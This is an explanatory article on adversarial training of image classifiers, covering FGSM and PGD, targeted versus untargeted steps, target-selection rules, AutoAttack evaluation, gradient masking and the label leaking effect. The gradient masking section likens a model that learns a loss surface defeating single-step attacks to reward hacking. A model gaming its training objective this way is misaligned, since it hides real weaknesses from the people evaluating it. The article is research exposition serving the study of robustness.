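# Targeted and Untargeted Adversaries in Adversarial Training, and the Label Leaking Effect

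## How adversarial training and its attacks work

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm called the attack makes small changes to the inputs so that the model misjudges them. The model then learns from these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, with their correct labels. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which can fail badly without it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, but one calculated change to each image reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

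An untargeted attack pushes an image away from its correct class, while a targeted attack pushes it towards one wrong class picked beforehand. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) defines the two by the outputs that count as success, which are every class but the true one for an untargeted attack and a single class for a targeted attack. Either kind can supply the images for training. The choice matters partly because some attacks that start from the correct label leave a trace of it in the image, an effect called label leaking.

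### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes an image, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the true label, y, is the one in the dataset. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did on an image. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

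Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. That gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

Nearly all the experiments use one of a few image collections. MNIST has small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The version of ImageNet in these experiments has photographs in 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images. Some of its classes are hard to tell apart, such as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples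 in Modern Machine Learning*). An untargeted attack that makes a model mistake one for the other technically succeeds but does little harm.

### The training objective

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so attacks are given a budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. Images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers tend to give ε in those units. The usual ε on CIFAR-10 is 8. On MNIST, where the images are close to pure black and white, researchers allow much more, often 0.3 of the full range.

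Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. The idea comes from robust optimisation, a field that Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s, and Zhang and colleagues still state the objective in this form. The objective is appealing because a small enough inner maximum guarantees that no perturbation within the budget fools the model.

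In practice, the training code solves the inner problem only approximately, by running an attack on each batch of images. It then makes an ordinary weight update on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it requires an exact maximiser and a smoother function than a typical neural network. Their evidence that the procedure works anyway is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

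The weight update uses the true label, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. A target class only affects how the attack changes the image. If an attack alters an image of a dog to make the model classify it as an aeroplane, the model still learns to classify the altered image as a dog.

### One step or many

The common attack that needs the least computation came from an argument about why adversarial examples exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If no input may change by more than ε, the output changes most when every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This changes the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a photograph, n can be in the hundreds of thousands, so many changes too small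 to see can add up to a large change in the output.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough to be attacked in the same way as a linear model, with the input gradient in place of the weights. The resulting fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is linear, but only approximates it for a deep network. Many of the later problems with FGSM training come from models for which this approximation has become poor.

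Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on FGSM images, giving equal weight to the clean and attacked versions of each image. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, their network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one big step with many small ones of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection clips it back to the edge of the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, so a pixel can reach the edge and still move back if the gradient changes sign.

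*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives targeted forms of both the single-step and the iterative attacks. The target label t replaces the true label, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attack is now meant to lower the loss on t.

| Attack | Untargeted (true label y) | Targeted (chosen class t) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) | x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) |
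| PGD, each step | xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))) | xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t))) |

Kurakin and colleagues usually targeted the least-likely class, the one the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Against ordinary ImageNet models, untargeted FGSM caused errors on about 63% to 69% of images, while the iterative attack targeting the least-likely class caused errors on more than 99%.

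The inner problem of adversarial training is to maximize the loss on the true label. Targeted attacks do this only indirectly, by lowering the loss on another class, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless got their best single-step results on ImageNet from targeted steps.

### Random start

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget instead of the clean image. The loss has many peaks within the allowed range, and different starts can lead to different peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. During training, they used one new random start per image in each pass through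 the data, since each image would get many different starts over many passes.

A random start matters far more for single-step attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with FGSM at a budget of 8 and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The model trained on attacks that started from the clean image had 0.00% accuracy because of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness specific to single-step training. Adding uniform noise to the image before the gradient step and clipping the result back into the budget raised accuracy to 44.01%.

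Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of noise to the non-zero starting point, whatever its exact form. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue more specifically that the noise helps by making the perturbation shorter. After a step of size ε from a random start, pixels whose noise pointed the same way as the step are clipped to the edge of the budget, while those whose noise pointed the other way end up inside it. About half the pixels therefore fall short of the full ε, which makes the perturbation roughly 18% shorter than plain FGSM's (a simple calculation for uniform noise). The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over this shorter distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the noise stops working at larger budgets, which fits their explanation better than the idea that any non-zero start is enough.

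### What each attack costs

Weaker attacks such as FGSM are useful in training only because they take less computation than stronger ones such as PGD. Each gradient takes one forward pass, from image to loss, and one backward pass, from the loss back to the weights or pixels. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch, for the weight update. FGSM training needs two of each, because the attack also needs a gradient. Training with ten PGD steps needs eleven of each, five and a half times as many as FGSM training. Random noise adds no passes, so FGSM needs the same number with or without a random start.

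Measured training times broadly follow the count. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954. The extra 83 minutes or so is manageable on CIFAR-10, but the multiplier matters more on ImageNet, where training takes far more computation. Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines even for single-step training, and when they tried iterative attacks during training, they found them computationally demanding and saw no benefit.

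### Measuring robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used can reach 95.2% after ordinary training, compared with 87.3% after PGD training.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on images that a particular attack has altered, so the number means little without the attack's name. Mądry and colleagues tested the same PGD-trained network, at a budget of 8, with attacks of increasing strength. It scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Each attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation in the budget, because another attack may fool the network on images where the first one failed.

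Testing a network with an attack that resembles its training attack can greatly overstate its robustness. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on single-step, least-likely-class adversarial images. At a perturbation budget of 8, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under the same single-step attack, but only 3.0% under the iterative version.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take the choice of test out of the hands of whoever is proposing a defence. It runs four attacks at fixed settings, with nothing to tune:

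- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm in targeted form, run against nine target classes with a loss built from differences between logits;
- a targeted version of an attack called FAB, also with nine targets;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they leave out 990 of 999. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but a couple of cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They propose it as the minimum test for a new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

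AutoAttack can also change which method looks best. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a single-step method called SSAT scored 51.5% against 50-step PGD, while standard PGD training scored 46.3%. Under AutoAttack, SSAT fell to 38.3% and PGD training only to 44.3%. The PGD-trained model's small drop is about what one would expect from Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. For models trained on other attacks, a PGD score alone is much weaker evidence of robustness.

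### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model resists gradient attacks because its gradients mislead the attack or vanish, even though inputs that fool the model still exist within the budget.

The simplest kind of gradient masking comes from extreme confidence. When the probability of the true label is almost one, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero. At ordinary numerical precision it can round to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its logits by a constant. The rescaling changed none of the model's decisions, so its true robustness stayed the same, but PGD went from useless to effective.

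Single-step training produces a subtler kind of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues observed that the model's weights affect both the loss on the attacked image and the gradient the attack uses to compute that image. A model can therefore reach a low training loss either by resisting every perturbation in the budget or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step produces a harmless perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues liken the second outcome to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

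They found signs of it in the ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how far two directions agree, where 1 means identical) of 0.13 in an ordinary network of the same design and 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were also larger on average, so a flat loss surface cannot be the explanation. The strongest evidence was that a least-likely-class step caused more errors when it was computed on a different, undefended network (36.3% of test images) than when it used the model's own gradients (26.6%).

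## What a targeted step and an untargeted step each do to an image

Wiyatno and colleagues describe an untargeted step as undoing some of the model's training, while a targeted step trains the image on a wrong label. The two steps often move an image in nearly the same direction, and the formula for the softmax gradient shows when this happens.

### Deriving the two directions

Write gₖ for the gradient of logit k with respect to the input. It points in the direction that raises the score of class k fastest. The cross-entropy loss on any class c is

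L(x, c) = −z_c + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Differentiating the first term gives −g_c. Differentiating the second gives a sum of all the logit gradients, in which gₖ has the weight exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). That weight is just the probability pₖ, so

∇ₓL(x, c) = ḡ − g_c, where ḡ = Σₖ pₖgₖ

Here ḡ is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

An untargeted step climbs the loss on the true label y, so it follows ḡ − g_y. Because the probabilities add up to one, this equals

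ḡ − g_y = Σ over k ≠ y of pₖ(gₖ − g_y)

Each term points towards one wrong class and away from the true one, and the more probable wrong classes get more weight.

A targeted step descends the loss on the target t, so it follows the opposite sign of that gradient:

g_t − ḡ = Σ over k ≠ t of pₖ(g_t − gₖ)

Now every term points towards t and away from some other class. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives the same sum for the features that feed the network's last layer. The true label doesn't appear in the sum, though the rule that picks t may use that label.

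Both attacks then keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient's length makes no difference unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

### When the two directions agree

With only two classes, y and t, the untargeted direction is p_t(g_t − g_y) and the targeted one is p_y(g_t − g_y). These differ only in length, so FGSM and its targeted form produce the same image.

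The difference in length can still matter for rounding. If the true logit leads by 6, the other class has a probability of about 0.0025, and the untargeted gradient is about 400 times shorter than the targeted one. This vanishing gradient makes an overconfident model look robust. A targeted attack's gradient instead fades once the attack has succeeded. According to Weng and colleagues, this becomes serious when the target logit leads by about 6. It mostly matters for attacks with many steps, since a single-step attack takes its only gradient at the start.

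With more classes, when the model is confident and correct, p_y is close to 1 and ḡ is close to g_y. The targeted direction is then roughly g_t − g_y, which points towards t and away from the predicted class. The untargeted step also moves away from the predicted class, but towards a mixture of the wrong classes weighted by their probabilities. Even if those probabilities are all tiny, their ratios still set the direction, because taking signs discards the overall size. The untargeted step is nearly a step towards one wrong class if that class holds most of the remaining probability, but it heads for no class in particular if hundreds of ImageNet classes share that probability.

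When a model confidently predicts a wrong class m, the untargeted direction is roughly g_m − g_y, which strengthens the existing mistake. A targeted step is roughly g_t − g_m, which moves the image away from m and carries little information about y.

### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies inputs with two coordinates into three classes. It gives one input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and class 1 is the true label. The logits are linear in the input, with gradients g₁ = (0, 0), g₂ = (1, −1) and g₃ = (−1, 1). The adversary can change each coordinate by at most 0.7.

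The average gradient is ḡ = 0.2 × (1, −1) + 0.1 × (−1, 1) = (0.1, −0.1). The rest follows by subtraction:

| Step | Direction before taking signs | Perturbation | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ḡ − g₁ = (0.1, −0.1) | (+0.7, −0.7) | 0.46, 0.53, 0.02 |
| Towards class 2, the most-confusing class | g₂ − ḡ = (0.9, −0.9) | (+0.7, −0.7) | 0.46, 0.53, 0.02 |
| Towards class 3, the least-likely class | g₃ − ḡ = (−1.1, 1.1) | (−0.7, +0.7) | 0.61, 0.04, 0.35 |

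In the last column, the perturbation (+0.7, −0.7) raises the logit of class 2 by 1.4 and lowers that of class 3 by 1.4. Multiplying the old probabilities by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.7, 0.81 and 0.025, and dividing these by their sum gives the new probabilities. Class 2 now has the highest probability, so the attack succeeds.

The least-likely step fails, since class 1 still has the highest probability, about 0.61. It raises the loss on the true label from 0.36 to 0.50, while the other two steps raise it to 0.79. Class 2 overtakes class 1 at a budget of about 0.63, but class 3 does so only at about 0.97. So at a budget of 0.7 the least-likely step gives the model an easier image to train on, and at a budget of 1 all three steps would make the model misclassify the image.

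The least-likely step is weak partly because it pushes down the runner-up, the class with the best chance of causing an error. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, work out how each loss would move the logits if an attack could change them directly. A real attack controls only the pixels, so the results are only a guide to direction. In their example, the probabilities are 0.64 for the true class, 0.29 for the runner-up and 0.07 for the least-likely class. The untargeted loss would move the three logits by −0.36, +0.29 and +0.07, with most of the upward push on the runner-up. The least-likely loss would move them by −0.64, −0.29 and +0.93.

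*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack at the easiest class, which is right about what counts as success. But a single untargeted gradient step follows the weighted mixture of the directions toward all the wrong classes, which may not point toward the easiest one.

An untargeted step can fail where a targeted step succeeds. Suppose that in the same example the true class has probability 0.5, one rival has 0.2 with gradient (1, −1), and five minor classes have 0.06 each with gradient (−1, 1). The true logit still doesn't move. The minor classes have a combined probability of 0.3, more than the rival's 0.2, so the untargeted step goes to (−0.7, +0.7). The true class falls to 0.28, but each minor class only reaches 0.14, so the model still classifies the image correctly. A step towards the rival would have raised the rival to 0.59 and lowered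 the true class to 0.36, and the model would have misclassified the image.

The untargeted step raises the loss to 1.26, compared with 1.02 for the targeted step, but only the targeted step changes the answer. The untargeted step is therefore better by the training objective, because adversarial training maximises the loss, whereas robust accuracy counts wrong answers. These two criteria are equivalent with two classes, but with a thousand they can rank two perturbations in opposite orders.

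### Choosing the target

The least-likely rule sets the target class to t = argmin over k of p(k | x). *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it for an iterative attack on ImageNet, to avoid trivial mix-ups between similar breeds of dog, since the least-likely class is usually very unlike the true one. This motive is unrelated to training. The rule suits a demonstration of how badly a classifier can fail, but that doesn't establish whether it suits an adversary with one step and a small perturbation budget.

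A random rule draws a target separately for each image. Definitions differ on whether the target can be the true label. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) draws from all K classes. On CIFAR-10, about one image in ten would therefore get its own label as the target, and the attack would make that image easier to classify correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) draws only from the incorrect labels.

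The most-confusing rule picks the wrong class with the highest probability, which Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, write as t = argmin over k ≠ y of L(x, k). When the model is right, this is the class it ranks second. When the model is wrong, it is the class the model already predicts, and the step reinforces the error. Telling these cases apart requires the true label. Wang and Zhang also exclude the true label when they pick the least-likely class, whereas the original rule can select it. With many classes this rarely matters, because the exclusion changes the target only when the model ranks the true class last.

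The remaining option is to attack every wrong class and keep the result that is worst for the model. Carlini and Wagner call this the "best case" because they take the attacker's point of view and report the easiest target. Their "worst case" is the hardest target, which is much less informative for a defender.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* why a sweep of targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, can find errors that an untargeted attack misses. Their example has one input coordinate and three classes, with linear logits. Moving left far enough makes one wrong class win. Moving right raises the other wrong class, but it never overtakes the true one within the budget. The untargeted attack climbs the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, from a random start. Half of the starts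 lead it right, where it fails, so at least one of two restarts succeeds 75% of the time. A sweep with one restart per wrong class always succeeds.

They repeated this with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found an error on 96.16% of the inputs where one existed, and on 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. The sweep found an error on every such input. It is guaranteed to do so for any linear model if it has at least one restart per wrong class and the set of allowed inputs is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a per-pixel budget does). The difference between two logits is linear in such a model, so gradient ascent on it can't get stuck. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better than the sweep.

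The sweep also follows a slightly different direction from the targeted steps above. For each target t, it increases z_t − z_y, so it moves exactly along g_t − g_y, however confident the model is. This requires the true label y for every target.

### What each rule costs

Picking one target adds almost no computation, because the forward pass that computes the loss also produces the class probabilities. The attack can use these to choose the least-likely or most-confusing class, then run the backward pass as usual. A random start can add one forward pass if the code chooses the target on the clean image but computes the gradient on the noisy one.

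The sweep is far more expensive. For K classes and an attack with n steps:

| Rule | Uses the true label? | Forward and backward passes, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Yes | n |
| Least-likely class | No | n |
| Random class | Only to exclude it | n |
| Most-confusing class | Yes | n |
| Every wrong class | Yes | (K − 1) × n |

The sweep also needs a final forward pass for each target to compare the results. For a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack takes 20 steps, so one target on ImageNet needs 20 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, and all 999 would need 19,980. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, the same attack takes 10 steps, so a sweep of the nine wrong classes needs 90 pairs. That is a lot of computation for training but manageable for a test. The targeted PGD in AutoAttack already uses 900 pairs on each image it attacks in full, with 100 iterations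 for each of its nine targets.

Attacking every wrong class takes a lot of compute, but there are ways to reduce it. Gowal and colleagues divide a fixed number of restarts among the targets, and suggest keeping only the wrong classes with the highest logits when there are too many. Carlini and Wagner sample 100 ImageNet classes at random. Random sampling is riskier for an attacker because it may leave out the few classes close to the true one, which are the most likely to give an error.

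### What each step gives away

For a given model and clean image, the FGSM perturbation depends only on the true label. In the three-class example, if the true label had been class 2, the direction would have been ḡ − g₂ = (−0.9, 0.9) and the perturbation (−0.7, +0.7). If it had been class 3, the perturbation would have been (+0.7, −0.7), the same as for class 1. So anyone who knew the gradients and saw the perturbation (−0.7, +0.7) could tell that the label was class 2, even though the model ranks that class second.

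A real image has thousands of coordinates instead of two, so different labels will usually give different sign patterns. Whether a network can recognize these patterns is an empirical question, since it receives only the altered image and has to separate the pattern from the original. Wang and Zhang argue that during untargeted training the model implicitly learns to infer the true label from the perturbation.

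The least-likely step, g_t − ḡ, doesn't use the true label, so it adds no information about the label beyond what the clean image and the model already provide. But it does contain information about the predicted class, because for a confident model ḡ is nearly the gradient of the predicted logit, and the step subtracts it. The predicted class is usually the true one, and the ordinary ImageNet model in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments classified 78.4% of clean images correctly. A network that learned to recover the predicted class from the perturbation and output it would score about as well on attacked images as on clean ones without becoming robust.

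This shortcut is more limited than the one FGSM offers, because repeating an earlier prediction only recovers clean accuracy, while reading the true label can raise accuracy above that. The target might also reveal something about the true label if images of one class tend to share a least-likely class. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* deliberately uses an extreme case of this. It poisons training data with perturbations whose target is a fixed function of the true label, such as the next class in a list, so a model that recognises the target can infer the label. It found that these consistent rules worked as poison, unlike the random, least-likely and most-confusing rules.

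Wang and Zhang recommend the most-confusing step as a way to avoid label leaking, and their model trained on it didn't get an inflated score. The derivation doesn't suggest that this step is any safer than FGSM. When the model is confident and correct, the step follows g_t − g_y, where t is the most likely wrong class. This direction is close to the untargeted one and contains the same true-label term. The derivation shows what information is available in a step, but what the model uses depends on training.

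There is some evidence that training without true-label attacks doesn't remove label leaking. Wang and Zhang trained a CIFAR-10 model on least-likely steps with no random start. Its accuracy was 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% on FGSM images and 0.0% against seven-step PGD. Masked gradients could explain why the FGSM perturbations did little harm, but harmless perturbations would leave accuracy near 92.6%. Accuracy was instead about five points higher, so the perturbations helped the model classify the images.

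Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, also report label leaking on CIFAR-10 without giving the attack the true labels. They measured the correlation between the input gradients at a least-likely image and at the FGSM image made from the same photograph, averaged over 128 test images. The correlation stayed high as the perturbation budget grew, both in an ordinary network and in two adversarially trained ones. They argue that this is why training on one kind of step gives robustness to the other.

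Their explanation for the leaking is that the loss can start to fall along the attack direction. In the adversarially trained networks, the gradient at the FGSM image became slightly opposed to the gradient at the clean image for budgets between about 1 and 3. Moving further along the original direction then lowers the loss on the true label, and accuracy rises. So a high score on attacked images can come from the shape of the loss surface, as well as from the network having learned to read the label.

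Attacking the predicted label instead of the true one, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend for testing, changes the adversarial image only when the model misclassifies the original. When the model is right, the two labels are the same, so the attack produces the same image, with the same trace of the true label.

On images the model misclassifies, an attack on the predicted label can make the true class more probable. Suppose the true label in the example is class 2, so the model's prediction of class 1 is wrong. An attack on the predicted label moves the image to (+0.7, −0.7) and raises the probability of class 2 from 0.20 to 0.53, which corrects the model. An attack on the true label would have cut it to 0.04. With only two classes, this happens on every misclassified image, because the true class is the only alternative to the predicted one and is therefore also the least-likely class.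 With more classes, the effect depends on where the true class ranks, and a true class in second place is the most likely to benefit. Such mistakes should be common on ImageNet, which has near-identical breeds of dog.

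## How label leaking was found and why it happens

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking in 2016 while scaling adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. One of their networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which can't happen under a perfect attack. The clean image is itself within the perturbation budget, so the worst image in the budget is at least as hard to classify.

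### The ImageNet experiment

The experiments used Inception v3, a large image classifier, trained in batches of 32. In each batch, attacked versions replaced 16 of the clean images. Each attacked image had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for a clean image, so attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight. Each attacked image had its own random budget between 0 and 16, because networks trained with a single fixed budget became robust only to that budget. About 70% of the budgets were 8 or less.

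One network trained on FGSM images and another on least-likely-class images, each for 150,000 iterations. Kurakin and colleagues then tested each network with its own training attack on the 50,000 validation images:

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
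| Single step towards the least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones at every budget. At a budget of 8, the gap was 12.1 percentage points, or 6,050 images. FGSM may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones, so it corrected at least 6,050 of the network's 11,700 mistakes on clean images, or about 52%.

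The gap is far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points. It also appeared in another comparison, where a network trained with FGSM for 90,000 steps scored 74.9% on clean images and 85.3% on FGSM images at a budget of 8. The network trained on least-likely steps showed no such gap.

### What counts as a leaked label

Kurakin and colleagues define leaking separately for each image. A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the image produced by an attack that uses the true label, but misclassifies a corresponding image from an attack that doesn't. This definition doesn't depend on how the model classifies the clean image. When enough labels leak, accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Labels can leak without this happening if the attack causes more new mistakes than the leaks correct.

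Other works define label leaking by a symptom. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) defines it as higher accuracy on adversarial examples than on clean ones, while *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) defines it as higher accuracy on larger perturbations than on smaller ones. The least-likely-trained network above meets only the second definition. Its accuracy rises from 72.8% at a budget of 2 to 73.4% at 8, but both figures are below its clean accuracy of 77.3%.

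The per-image definition also has a weakness, because the result depends on which label-free attack is chosen for comparison. In the earlier linear example with one rival class and five minor ones, the untargeted step left the answer correct, but a step towards the rival made it wrong. The rival ranked second, so an attack could have picked it without the true label. Under the definition, the label leaked, even though the model had never trained on a perturbation and the untargeted step was simply the weaker attack on that image.

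Comparing FGSM with the same attack computed from the predicted label instead of the true label avoids much of this problem. The two attacks differ only on clean examples that the model misclassifies, so only those examples can count as leaks.

### Why the effect had gone unnoticed

Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014. The leak was largest at a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images.

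The overall accuracy had hidden this. At a budget of 0.25, the network's 17.9% error rate amounts to about 1,790 images, far more than the number of leaked labels. At seven budgets between 0.05 and 0.5, its error rate was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so comparing the two accuracies would not have revealed the leaking.

There was also little room for such a gain on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues reported clean error rates of 0.77% to 0.83% over five training runs, or about 80 images per run. Even if leaking had corrected all of them and FGSM had caused no new errors, accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* gives the same explanation for why the effect is visible on ImageNet but not on MNIST.

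CIFAR-10 is between the two in difficulty, and the blog post reports label leaking there as well. A 110-layer network trained with half of each batch replaced by FGSM images scored 92.12% on clean images and 94.81% on FGSM images at a budget of 6.

### Why FGSM cannot lower the loss of a linear model

It seems odd that FGSM could make an image easier to classify, and on a linear model it can't. Cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits, and if the logits are linear in the pixels, the loss is convex in the image too. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so after an FGSM step of size ε,

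L(x + δ, y) ≥ L(x, y) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The sum on the right is never negative, so the loss can't fall. With two classes, FGSM therefore can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, because a higher loss on the true label means a lower probability for that label.

With more classes, an untargeted step can occasionally correct the model's answer while raising the loss. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.30, a rival has 0.32 and ten minor classes share the remaining 0.38. If opposite perturbations favour the rival and the minor classes, as in the earlier example, the untargeted step raises the probabilities of the minor classes. At a budget of 0.7, the true class falls to 0.16, but the rival falls to 0.04 and each minor class reaches only 0.08. The true class is now the most probable, so the model answers correctly even though its loss is higher.

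Such cases are unlikely to explain the ImageNet result, because FGSM at a budget of 8 cut the accuracy of an Inception v3 network without adversarial training from 76.8% to 37.9%. If the loss itself falls over the step, the loss surface must be curved.

### A worked example with curvature

The margin is the true logit minus the highest wrong logit, so the model is right when it is positive. Let t be the distance that every pixel has moved in the FGSM direction, and suppose the margin along that line is

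m(t) = m₀ − 0.05t + 0.02t²

The margin on the clean image is m₀. The linear term is negative, so a small FGSM step lowers the margin, as intended. The squared term is the curvature, which FGSM does not account for. At a budget of 8, the linear term alone gives a fall of 0.40 in the margin, but the full formula gives a rise of 0.88.

| Image | t = 0 (clean) | t = 1.25 | t = 2.5 | t = 4 | t = 8 (full step) |
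|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when clean, m₀ = −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Barely right when clean, m₀ = 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The full step corrects the first image and would correct any image with a clean margin between −0.88 and 0, so accuracy on attacked images can rise above clean accuracy.

The model classifies the second image correctly both when it is clean and after the full step, but misclassifies it at t = 1.25, where the margin is about −0.01. So the same curve can inflate the FGSM score and hide a real adversarial example inside the budget.

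For budgets up to t = 1.25, the margin falls all the way along the line, so the full step is the most harmful one. Mądry and colleagues note that in real networks, too, the loss is often close enough to linear at small budgets for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

Training can produce a curve like this because the loss on attacked images is computed only at the point where the FGSM step ends. Raising the margin there lowers the training loss even if the margin stays low earlier in the step. Random budgets vary where the step ends, but they didn't prevent label leaking in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment.

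*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that these degenerate solutions come from training on worst-case perturbations of a fixed size, because each image's distance from the decision boundary changes as the model learns. The ImageNet result suggests that varying the size at random isn't enough to avoid them, but it doesn't rule out adapting the size to each image.

The quadratic is only a local approximation. It rises without limit, whereas the ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.0% between budgets of 8 and 16. It also covers only one line through the image, and a multi-step attack can leave that line and do much more damage.

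### Measurements on real networks

The same fall and rise in accuracy appears in a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network that Na and colleagues trained on least-likely steps. The network's accuracy was 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM with a budget of 2, and 95.2% under FGSM with a budget of 16. An iterative attack with a budget of 4 reduced it to 9.2%.

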